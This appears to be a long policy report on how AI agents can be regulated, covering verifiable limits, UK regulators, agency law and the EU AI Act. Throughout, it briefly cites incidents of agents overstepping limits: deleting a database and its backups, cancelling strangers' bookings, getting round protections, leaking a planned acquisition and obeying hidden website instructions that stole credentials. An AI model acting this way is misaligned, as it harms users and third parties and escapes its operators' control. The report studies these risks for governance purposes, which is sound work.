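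Two of Krueger's three incidents are also poor evidence that only a shutdown would work. An enforced approval rule would have saved Yue's email, and a limit on which programs an agent could start might have prevented the mining. His argument depends on far more capable systems that might defeat such limits. If those systems are close and governments cannot contain them, a shutdown may be justified despite its enormous downsides, and Ball's warning that a ban would drive agents into crime is a weak objection to a ban on building them.

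Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends making the best models widely available so that defenders can find flaws in their own software, while tightening controls on unsupervised internet access, credentials and autonomous attack abilities. This fits the July break-in, in which the safeguards in commercial models hindered the defenders more than the attackers. The article concedes that such controls would not stop every bad actor.

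### What an outside regulator could verify

A legal limit does little if nobody outside the company can tell whether it is in force. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing deployed AI models, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer their customers. Commercial technology already supports 15 of them. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating as Ansari on five.

The ratings describe whether the technology is available, not whether a regulator could rely on it. The last column below follows from how each mechanism works.

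| Limit | Available now? | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on requests per minute | Yes | Whether the provider rejects requests above the cap |
| Off-switch for an account | Yes | Whether a suspended account stops working |
| Rules on permitted actions | Yes | The operator's settings and logs, with its cooperation |
| Sandbox for tools | Yes, but usually built by the customer | The sandbox itself, through an inspection |
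| Signed tool calls | From two of the four companies | Little yet, because the signatures mainly serve the provider |
| Hardware that certifies what it ran | In about two to three years | Which model and software ran |

Ansari lists request caps and off-switches among seven mechanisms that could be a national regulator's main tools. Sandboxes and rules on actions are only supporting measures, because a company can set their details better than a legislature can. A regulator can order a hospital to have such rules, but it would have to inspect the hospital's systems to know whether they work.

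A cap on the number of steps an agent may take alone would be particularly hard to verify from outside. A request cap would not enforce it, since that only limits how fast an account can use a model, and Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into a single session. The regulator would therefore depend on the operator's own count. A signed log would make that count harder to alter, but providers have not yet agreed on a form of signature that outsiders can verify.

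Some limits are visible to anyone who uses the product. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require. These include a control that lets the user pause the agent or take over, approval rules that users can set, and a display of whether the agent's sandbox is still secure. They compare such a law to those that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

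Government institutes and outside evaluators could check such features without access to the developer's servers, for example by starting a long task, pressing pause and seeing whether the agent stops cleanly. A pause control that passed this test would have helped Yue. Feng and colleagues advise regulators to begin with features that companies have little commercial reason to add. Many developers already show users what an agent is doing, for example, but few report on the state of the sandbox.

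Visible controls can make users feel safer than they are. Users may approve requests without reading them, and a display may show that a sandbox is secure when it isn't. An evaluator would have to test what the agent does as well as what the screen shows.

### Who has to install the check

The main objection to all these limits is that the operator usually has to install them. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent's software can act without consulting the checking program, from enforced compliance, in which it cannot. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee, and the owner of a private computer decides which one applies. Ansari's ratings also assume a cooperative operator. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government that runs models on its own machines, and most of those that depend on a commercial platform become ineffective when someone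 runs an open-weight model at home.

Osogami relies on the law to punish operators who leave the check out. This should work for hospitals, banks and other firms that have money to lose and expect inspections, but it would do much less to deter an anonymous hobbyist. Legislators could also require developers to supply agents with the limits already switched on.

A better reply is to have someone other than the operator control the check. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, only the hub, not the agent, can perform the action. A pharmacy that ran the hub could refuse any prescription that arrived without the required evidence, regardless of who operated the agent or which model it used. Ansari finds a similar advantage in controls outside the model, because retraining can remove a model's refusals but not a separate permission check or an account suspension.

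This works only if the action needs somebody else's system. Deleting files on the owner's own computer does not need one, but the owner usually bears the loss and so has a good reason to keep the check switched on.

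## Regulators who apply existing law and guidance

A regulator can use existing law to influence how a company offers an agent. Meta told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about its plans for Muse in the weeks before launching it in the United Kingdom on 24 November 2026. The CMA enforces British consumer law, which applies to products and services of every kind. After they discussed customers' legal rights, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer, according to a statement by the CMA (2026) on launch day.

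### What four British regulators ask of companies

The CMA works with three other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). Each regulator enforces a different part of that law.

| Regulator | Field | Example |
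|---|---|---|
| CMA | Consumer protection and competition | A company advertises that its agent always asks before spending, but it doesn't |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services | An agent recommends investments or makes payments |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection | An agent forwards a customer's file to a stranger |
| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | An agent fills a social media site with illegal posts |

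In its statement on Muse, the CMA says consumer law requires an agent's supplier to describe the agent as it really works and warn customers of its limitations. The supplier must also explain what the agent could do with more access or autonomy, and make the controls easy to use. The terms and conditions must not contain surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

These duties could have helped the reporter whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs without asking him. The CMA can act against a supplier for misleading British customers if it tells them its agent asks permission before a purchase and the agent often doesn't. The same law forbids suppliers to leave out key information, and that ban might cover a hidden commission like the one on Marla's phonograph.

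The CMA also advises customers to check an agent's settings regularly and perhaps to give it little autonomy at first. This is sensible, but Anthropic found that its users approved more actions automatically as they gained experience. A warning at sign-up may have little effect six months later, so the duty to keep the controls simple probably matters more.

Businesses that use agents to deal with customers also have duties. The law firm Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* summarises earlier CMA guidance for these businesses. They should have people regularly review how an agent handles prices, refunds and complaints, and correct the agent promptly if it breaks the rules, particularly if it serves many people or vulnerable customers.

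The regulators can impose large fines. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. The ICO can fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher. Actual fines are often far lower. In 2019 the ICO said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million after hackers stole customers' details, but a year later it fined the airline £20 million.

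Financial law is harder to apply to agents. British banks normally have to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login and asks it to book a cheap hotel, and it books one for £900. She authorised the agent to make a payment, but arguably not this one. Under the existing rules, either the bank or the customer bears the loss, unless one of them can recover it from the agent's supplier. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published as Muse launched, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

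### Data protection and the ICO's enquiries

On 8 October the ICO disclosed that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO was responding to cases in which agents got round protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

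Data protection law places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a plumbing firm uses an agent to follow up its quotes, the firm is normally the controller, and the company that runs the software is a processor. But the agent might search a customer's social media to write a more persuasive email and work out that he has just divorced, which is information neither company chose to collect.

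The ICO discussed this difficulty in a report on agentic AI and did not treat the agent as a third party that could take the blame. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* explains that an agent has no legal personality, so the organisation that deploys it remains responsible. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells business owners that responsibility mostly does not lie with the company that built the tool. That gives the plumber a reason to be careful about what the agent can access, but he cannot inspect the model and may have little power to negotiate with its developer.

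Data protection law can also apply when an agent destroys information. If the agent that deleted a company's database and backups in April had instead deleted a British firm's customer records and their backups, the loss would have counted as a data breach. The firm would have had to tell the ICO within 72 hours unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Deleting engineering drawings would not create this duty, because they contain no personal data.

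The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Its six themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) describes the 30 detailed requests, which cover logs that reveal tampering, six-part agent identifiers, and isolating sessions to keep one customer's data out of another's task. Many firms would struggle to answer. For example, a log of self-declared names in Model Context Protocol requests would be weak evidence of which agent was calling.

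The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO describes in *Next steps*. Courts and the ICO must take such a code into account when they decide whether someone broke data protection law, although breaking the code is not in itself unlawful. If the code recommended tamper-evident logs, a firm without them would have to show that it had protected people's data in some other way. The code could give some of the researchers' proposals legal weight without a new act of Parliament.

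The ICO is applying existing law to particular industries. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on online advertising, discusses agents that shop for consumers. Its topics include accountability, users' control over their information, and assurance across the advertising supply chain.

After two years of scrutiny by the ICO, ten large developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, have changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. But the ICO says that current methods of training models still make it hard to comply with data protection law, and it has raised this with the government. One unsolved problem is how to remove a person's details from a model that has already been trained on them. In *AI agents*, a commentary on the ICO's announcement, Neely (2026) stresses that the ICO had made enquiries and secured commitments but had not found anyone in breach.

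### Agency law when the agent is software

The regulators' position resembles a much older rule, that an employer is responsible for what its staff do at work. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could book first and claim the reduction within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

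Lawyers call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Agency law determines when the agent's acts bind the principal, and requires the agent to be loyal and stay within its authority. Economists study the same relationship as the principal-agent problem. The agent usually knows more than the principal about its own actions and may have different aims, so the principal needs ways to keep it honest.

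In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt applies agency law and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to AI agents. American agency law does not recognise a computer program as an agent, so Kolt uses it as a guide to likely problems, such as an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, favours someone else's interests or passes the work to another agent. He doubts that the usual remedies will work as well on software. A bonus will not motivate an agent that has no use for money, and a person cannot easily follow decisions that an agent makes very quickly and for reasons that are hard to interpret.

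A simple calculation shows how much monitoring loses when threats do not work. Suppose a clerk can gain £100 by approving a false refund. The shop checks one refund in 20 and dismisses anyone who cheats, which would cost the clerk £5,000:

```
expected loss from cheating = 1/20 × £5,000 = £250
```

A clerk who would gain £100 by cheating risks dismissal, which would cost him more, so checking 5% of refunds deters nearly all the cheating. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an AI agent that customers have learned to trick into approving false refunds, so the same checks catch only 5% of those refunds.

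Software also has advantages over clerks for the shop. A second program could check every refund before payment, and the shop can correct all copies of a faulty agent at once. Desai and Riedl similarly reply to Kolt that the services an agent calls already do much of the checking. But the shop has to pay for its own checks, and it will do so more readily if it bears the cost of the errors. Fining the shop therefore restores the incentive to prevent errors, which threatening the agent cannot do.

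Loyalty is harder to enforce because a customer may never learn that her agent favoured a shop that paid commission. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, finds no requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts of interest. It proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

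An agent can be perfectly loyal to its user and still harm other people, as the one that cancelled strangers' gym reservations did. Kolt therefore wants agents to take account of the interests of people other than their users, and outsiders to be able to see what agents do and hold someone liable for it.

### Judging an agent that has no intentions

Many laws depend on what someone intended, which makes little sense for software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge an AI system's behaviour by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way, and hold responsible the people and companies that design and use it. They argue that replacing an employee with a program should not reduce the care a company owes its customers.

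In the gym case, a court could ask whether a reasonable assistant, told to get someone into a full class, would cancel strangers' bookings, without having to ask whether the agent meant to harm them. A reasonable assistant clearly would not, so the court would then have to decide whether the user, the developer or both failed to take reasonable precautions.

Much of the law that British regulators enforce already works like this. The CMA can act against a misleading advertisement because of its likely effect on an average consumer, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Data protection law requires a firm's security to be appropriate to the risk. For hacking, however, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires prosecutors to prove that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, so a British prosecutor would have had much the same difficulty with the July break-in as an American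 one.

An objective standard still requires comparing the agent with something, and a person may be the wrong comparison. A person who reads 20 reviews before buying a phonograph has been careful, but an agent could read 2,000 in a few minutes. Expecting only what a person would do is too lenient on suppliers of very capable agents, but if courts expect what the best agent could do, supplying a product that was acceptable last year may be negligent now. Ayres and Balkin's rule about replacing an employee sets a minimum, which is enough for the gym case but not for a task that no person could do.

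### Detailed advice in Singapore, and China's binding rules

British regulators can punish a bad outcome, but they have so far given little detail on how to build a safe agent. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives more of this guidance but is voluntary. It advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and help users act responsibly.

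A shop following the framework would consider which systems the refund agent can change and whether mistakes can be reversed. It would restrict the agent's tools accordingly and have a person approve the largest refunds. It would test the agent, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. The framework also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right, which could lead the person to approve refunds without reading them.

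Singapore's framework gives a careful company more practical help than a general duty to treat customers fairly does, and Singapore can revise it as agents change. Companies can ignore the framework without penalty, though they remain liable under Singapore's other laws. Britain could combine practical guidance with enforceable duties if the ICO's code were as specific as Singapore's framework.

China's March 2026 guidelines on OpenClaw were also recommendations, but Chinese regulators can use existing binding rules. Measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 make a provider responsible for the content its service produces. If a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must act, for example by restricting or suspending the user, and report the matter. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. The authorities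 can also have a non-compliant foreign service blocked.

Those measures mainly concern what a model writes, so they fit an agent that publishes a false article better than one that deletes a database. They also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover a prototype like the one behind the July break-in.

### Operators the regulators cannot reach

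Existing law works best on a company like Meta, which sells openly in Britain, has money to lose and wants to keep its customers. Regulators can do much less when the operator is a private person, because data protection law exempts people who use personal data purely for personal or household purposes. If an OpenClaw owner lets her agent read her friends' messages to plan a party, she has no duties under that law. A company that supplied the agent as an online service would normally still have duties, but if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, there may be no company handling the data.

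The exemption does not cover making someone's details public. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked a programmer by name might therefore have broken British data protection law, if it applied, but the ICO would first have to identify the operator.

A foreign company whose identity is known can also resist a regulator for years. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about £7.5 million for collecting pictures of British people from the internet. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back.

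Even large companies that do business in Britain do not always cooperate early. On 16 November, eight days before Muse launched, the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter in which the regulators told the Chancellor and other ministers what they expected of firms. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The CMA had several weeks with Meta's terms because Meta had told it about the launch. A company that did not disclose its plans could launch an agent first, and the regulators would have to investigate while people were already using it.

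The regulators also have to encourage the industry they supervise. In January two ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, building on its earlier commitments to support economic growth. The ICO (2026) responded in May with a plan that included the AI code. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, from March, also describes regulation as enabling innovation. Clear guidance can help with both supervision and innovation, but a regulator responsible for both may hesitate to delay a popular product over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

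Public services are another gap. Loosemore points out that the regulators understandably concentrate on consumers, and he knows of no published government position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could leave someone unable to pay the rent, and a chargeback would not recover the money. He wants ministers to set the rules for such agents before technology companies do so in practice.

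## The EU AI Act applied to agents

While British regulators are applying laws that mostly do not mention AI, the European Union has a law written for it, though it too predates most agents. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before AutoGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. An American start-up whose agent screens applicants for a job in Lyon therefore has to comply.

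The Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that books a flight meets this definition. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's advice website, treats the existing definitions as sufficient, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

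Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that the Act covers agents but argue that it suits them badly. They say the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each risk is the responsibility of a company with a clear role.

### An agent that books travel and an agent that screens applicants

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

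An agent that only books travel fits nothing in Annex III, however much of the customer's money it can spend. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act merely encourages companies to follow the high-risk rules voluntarily for such systems. The agent still may not manipulate people in harmful ways, and since 2 August 2026 its provider has had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent telephones a hotel, the receptionist should learn that the caller is software. But this duty protects people and apparently does not require an agent to identify itself to a website, so it would not have helped Amazon to recognise Comet.

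An agent that screens job applicants is a clearer case, because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) say that adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose. An agent that ranks 500 applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act exempts narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as converting CVs to a single file format, but not scoring that affects who gets an interview.

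The start-up could not avoid the rules by using one agent to read CVs, another to search the web and a third to calculate scores, because the draft treats linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on a safety test for agents, suggests that this rule could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That goes further than the draft, which requires the combined system to be intended for a high-risk purpose.

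The line between the two examples is not entirely clear. Under the draft, a platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers is high-risk because the ranking affects the workers' livelihoods. A travel agent that also chose freelance tour guides might therefore be high-risk, but one that only compared the guides' price offers probably would not be.

Many agents have no single purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that presents its agent as useful for almost anything will generally be treated as intending the foreseeable high-risk uses too, which could bring many popular assistants under the high-risk rules. Providers can avoid this by excluding such uses consistently in all their materials, so the first effect may be more careful marketing. Forbidding applicant screening in the terms of service, for example, won't help if the advertisements promote it. The guidelines are not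 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act's classification by purpose leaves out much of what has gone wrong with agents so far. Agents have cancelled strangers' gym bookings, deleted a company's database and published an attack on a programmer, none of which is a use listed in Annex III. The annex mainly covers systems that make or influence important decisions about people, while these agents did harm by taking actions nobody had asked for.

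### Duties on the model underneath

Either agent would probably run on a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread across the EU. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training exceeded the Act's computing threshold, but the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools. The Act may therefore impose few duties relating to the travel agent but many relating to the model it runs on.

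A developer of such a model has to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can presume that it complies with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and note that Meta has refused to sign.

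The code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must test a model with the tools and surrounding software it would have as part of an agent, and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. Their security measures must also guard against a model copying itself outside the developer's control, which is one way a self-sovereign agent could begin.

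On paper, this is the part of the EU's rules that suits agents best, but each developer chooses the measures it considers appropriate and has to justify them. The code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents as possible safeguards but doesn't require them.

### What each company can see

When a company builds an agent on another company's model, both have duties under the Act. Suppose a furniture retailer in Lyon uses a start-up's agent to screen applicants for driving jobs, and the start-up rents the underlying model from a developer. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system, and the retailer is the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

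| Company | Main duties | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, inform the start-up of its abilities and limits | Which tools the agent has, and that it is judging drivers |
| Start-up that sells the agent | Manage risks, design for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, write instructions | How the developer trained the model, and what the agent finds once in use |
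| Retailer | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep logs, assign competent staff | Why the model gave an applicant a low score |
| Website the agent consults | None under these three roles | That its page affects someone's job |

Now suppose the agent has a browser. While checking an applicant, it finds a report of a dangerous-driving conviction on a local news site that nobody at the start-up had heard of. It gives her a low score, but the convicted driver is another woman with the same name. The developer handled a request and a page of text, the start-up had not considered this site when it assessed the agent, and the retailer saw only a ranking. The site's publisher did not know that an agent was using the article to judge anyone.

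The Act is meant to close these gaps by making companies share information. A developer must give those who build on its model a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this is too vague, since a developer could describe strong general performance and add a few broad warnings. The start-up would have little way to demand more.

Responsibility can also move to the customer. If the retailer bought the travel agent and told it to screen applicants, the retailer would normally become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Under amendments adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its agent for high-risk use. The same wording also keeps the agent out of the high-risk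 class.

Each tool an agent connects to can bring it under further laws. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* calls every new connection "a new regulatory surface". For example, an agent that starts publishing posts may come under the EU's rules for online platforms. A start-up that lets its agent choose among thousands of websites cannot work out all its legal duties beforehand. But it could limit the screening agent to official licence records, which would have prevented the mistake about the driver.

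### Duties that assume a stable system

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act deals with five problems, beginning with unreliable performance. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

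The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to measure when the screening agent reads a driving licence. But there may be no correct answer to which of two qualified drivers is better, just as there is none when an agent divides scarce housing aid between families. Robustness suits agents better because it concerns how a system copes with changing conditions. However, the Act mostly describes robustness as handling technical faults and having backups, and these measures would not have stopped Claude's customers from talking it into discounts.

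Providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It is unclear whether this covers harm that arises when several systems interact. Researchers found that pricing programs at German petrol stations had learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense, although each program may have worked as its maker intended.

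The second problem is misuse by criminals, who can run an agent themselves or hijack somebody else's. For example, hidden instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal its user's credentials. The Act puts the strongest duties against misuse on developers, who can limit access to a dangerous model. High-risk systems must also resist tampering, but the attacks the Act names mostly target the model, its training data or a single input. An attacker could instead give an agent a series of tasks that each look harmless.

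The Act leaves privacy mainly to data protection law, which expects a company to know in advance what data it will use and why. An agent can move information from one setting to another in ways that nobody planned. In 2025 a start-up's agent told an outsider about a possible company acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Deployers of high-risk systems may have to assess the effect on privacy before they start using them, but they cannot describe data that an agent has yet to find. They would have to update the assessment as the agent's behaviour changed, but the Act does not clearly require this.

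Gardhouse and colleagues use "equity" to mean both who benefits from agents and whether agents treat people fairly. The Act only encourages wide access to AI, but it has binding rules against unfair decisions. Amazon once abandoned a recruitment program that marked down CVs mentioning women's activities. Once the delayed rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for such bias. A public hospital that used the screening agent would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The furniture retailer generally would not, although its applicants need the work just as much.

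### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for agents whose actions are fast, hard to follow and sometimes irreversible.

The main difficulty in overseeing the screening agent is noticing its mistakes. Software can hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it, like the pre-action checks that several researchers propose. But if the agent wrongly ranks ten good drivers below the top 20 of 500 applications, a recruiter who reads only those 20 will miss all ten. Reading 30 of the other 480 at random would give her roughly an even chance of finding at least one. The Act requires her employer to choose someone competent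 for this work, but does not set how many applications she must read.

There may also be a gap between the two companies' duties. The start-up must design oversight measures or specify them for the retailer, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the retailer to carry out complex measures. A court could read the law more strictly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. The start-up would help by writing "read 30 rejected applications at random each week" into its instructions instead of a general request for human review.

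### Who fills in the details and who enforces them

Under the Act, industry helps write the detailed rules and companies mostly check their own compliance. European standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry, are drafting the technical standards for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues say these standards describe how to measure accuracy but don't set a required level. Providers also classify their own systems, and most can be sold without an authority's approval. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, and the Commission's examples may since have settled some of those cases.

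National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since the June amendments, the AI Office also generally supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model. If OpenAI built a travel agent on its own model, the AI Office would be the main supervisor of both. For the start-up's agent, a national authority would supervise the system and the AI Office would supervise the model.

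The authorities can demand documents, inspect business premises without notice, impose fines and order a recall. They can also ask other companies to restrict the APIs through which people reach a dangerous system. A rejected driver cannot sue under the Act itself, but she can complain to a national authority or rely on another law, such as the ban on discrimination.

Serious incidents are harder to investigate when several companies are involved, because a provider has to report an incident only if it can establish a causal link to its system or model. In the case of the mistaken conviction, the developer could blame the start-up's browser tool, and the start-up could blame the news site.

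Expert staff are also scarce. The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, with a target of 140, but only some of them work on enforcing these rules. The experts who led work on the Code of Practice wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare salaries for technical specialists:

| Employer | Salary range for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
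| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| European offices of leading AI companies | $241,000 to $422,000, sometimes more |

METR employs about 30 people, who work almost entirely on evaluating the risks of agents. Only a few researchers investigated the July break-in, but they learned a good deal, so even a small team can be useful if it has the skills and the access. The AI Office can demand access that METR has to negotiate for, but the Office may struggle to hire people who know what to look for.

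### Three lessons for other legislators

Gardhouse and colleagues draw three lessons for governments inside and outside the EU. They think the Act concentrates too much on the model or system as a product. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools and permissions, which its owner can change quickly. California and New York have avoided some of this difficulty by basing their new AI laws on the size of the developer, but those laws could miss a small company with a dangerous agent. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather have regulators focus on the places where agents work and use contract, tort and financial law there.

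Their second lesson concerns the "many-hands problem", in which so many companies influence an agent that none can see or control the whole risk. Dividing up legal duties does not solve this if a company lacks the information or technical means to carry out its share. They suggest collecting the reports that companies already file in one place, such as the AI Office. That might reveal a pattern, such as ten employers reporting that screening agents were confusing people with the same name.

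Regulators need to monitor agents after release. The Act relies mainly on documents that companies prepare before sale and update from time to time, but an agent may get a new tool the day after an update. Continuous monitoring would catch more of these changes, but the AI Office would need far more staff and computing power, and companies would have to hand over records of what their customers' agents do.

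### Oversight of the layer that coordinates agents

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes shifting oversight towards "orchestration", the software layer that coordinates several agents. This layer divides a job into tasks, assigns each to an agent, passes results between them and decides when to pause for human approval. It may also send some tasks to cheaper models.

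In the screening example, the coordinating software might send half of the applications to a strong model and the rest to a weak one. Applicants would then get unequal treatment even if each model behaved as its developer had described. Testing either model alone would not reveal the problem, but an inspector who examined the software would find the rule that divided the applications.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the law should treat agents as systems, with duties in addition to those on the models inside them. This is compatible with the Commission's draft, under which linked agents are assessed as a whole. This approach works best when one company runs the coordinating software. If a retailer's agent negotiates with a haulage firm's agent, neither firm controls the exchange, and there may be no shared software to inspect.

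In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse asks the AI Office for guidance on interactions between agents, because the Code of Practice recognises the risk but does not say what to do about it. It is unclear whether a model's developer bears any responsibility when two agents cause harm together but neither has produced a harmful output on its own.

### Contracts that an agent makes

The AI Act does not determine whether a traveller is bound when her AI agent accepts a hotel's terms. That depends on contract law, most of which differs between EU countries. Any contract is between the traveller and the hotel, and the agent is not a party to it, but the traveller may never have seen the terms or wanted that room.

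EU consumer law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases without giving a reason. A customer whose agent chose the wrong phonograph could usually return it. The right does not cover hotel rooms for particular dates or ordinary plane tickets, so mistakes by an agent that books travel can be harder to undo.

Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authority an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. For the travel agent, green might cover searching for flights, amber might cover a booking that the traveller has to confirm, and red might cover a contract too risky for the agent to make. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Such a list might include making a will.

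A fixed list has an advantage over private instructions because a hotel can read a statute but does not know what a traveller told her agent. However, the hotel would also need to know that it was dealing with an agent.

Some of the necessary technology is on its way. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that the EU's new digital identity wallet can carry proof of an agent's authority, including a spending limit, an expiry date and the actions it may take. Payments also require strong customer authentication, which usually means two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Approving each payment gives a traveller a chance to catch a wrong booking, but it also makes the agent less useful.

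### The delayed timetable

The rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments postponed them in June through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards were late.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency towards people who deal with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
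| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU can therefore act against the developer of the model inside a screening agent, but it cannot yet apply the high-risk rules to the agent itself. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, providers of such agents don't have to report serious incidents under those rules before December 2027.

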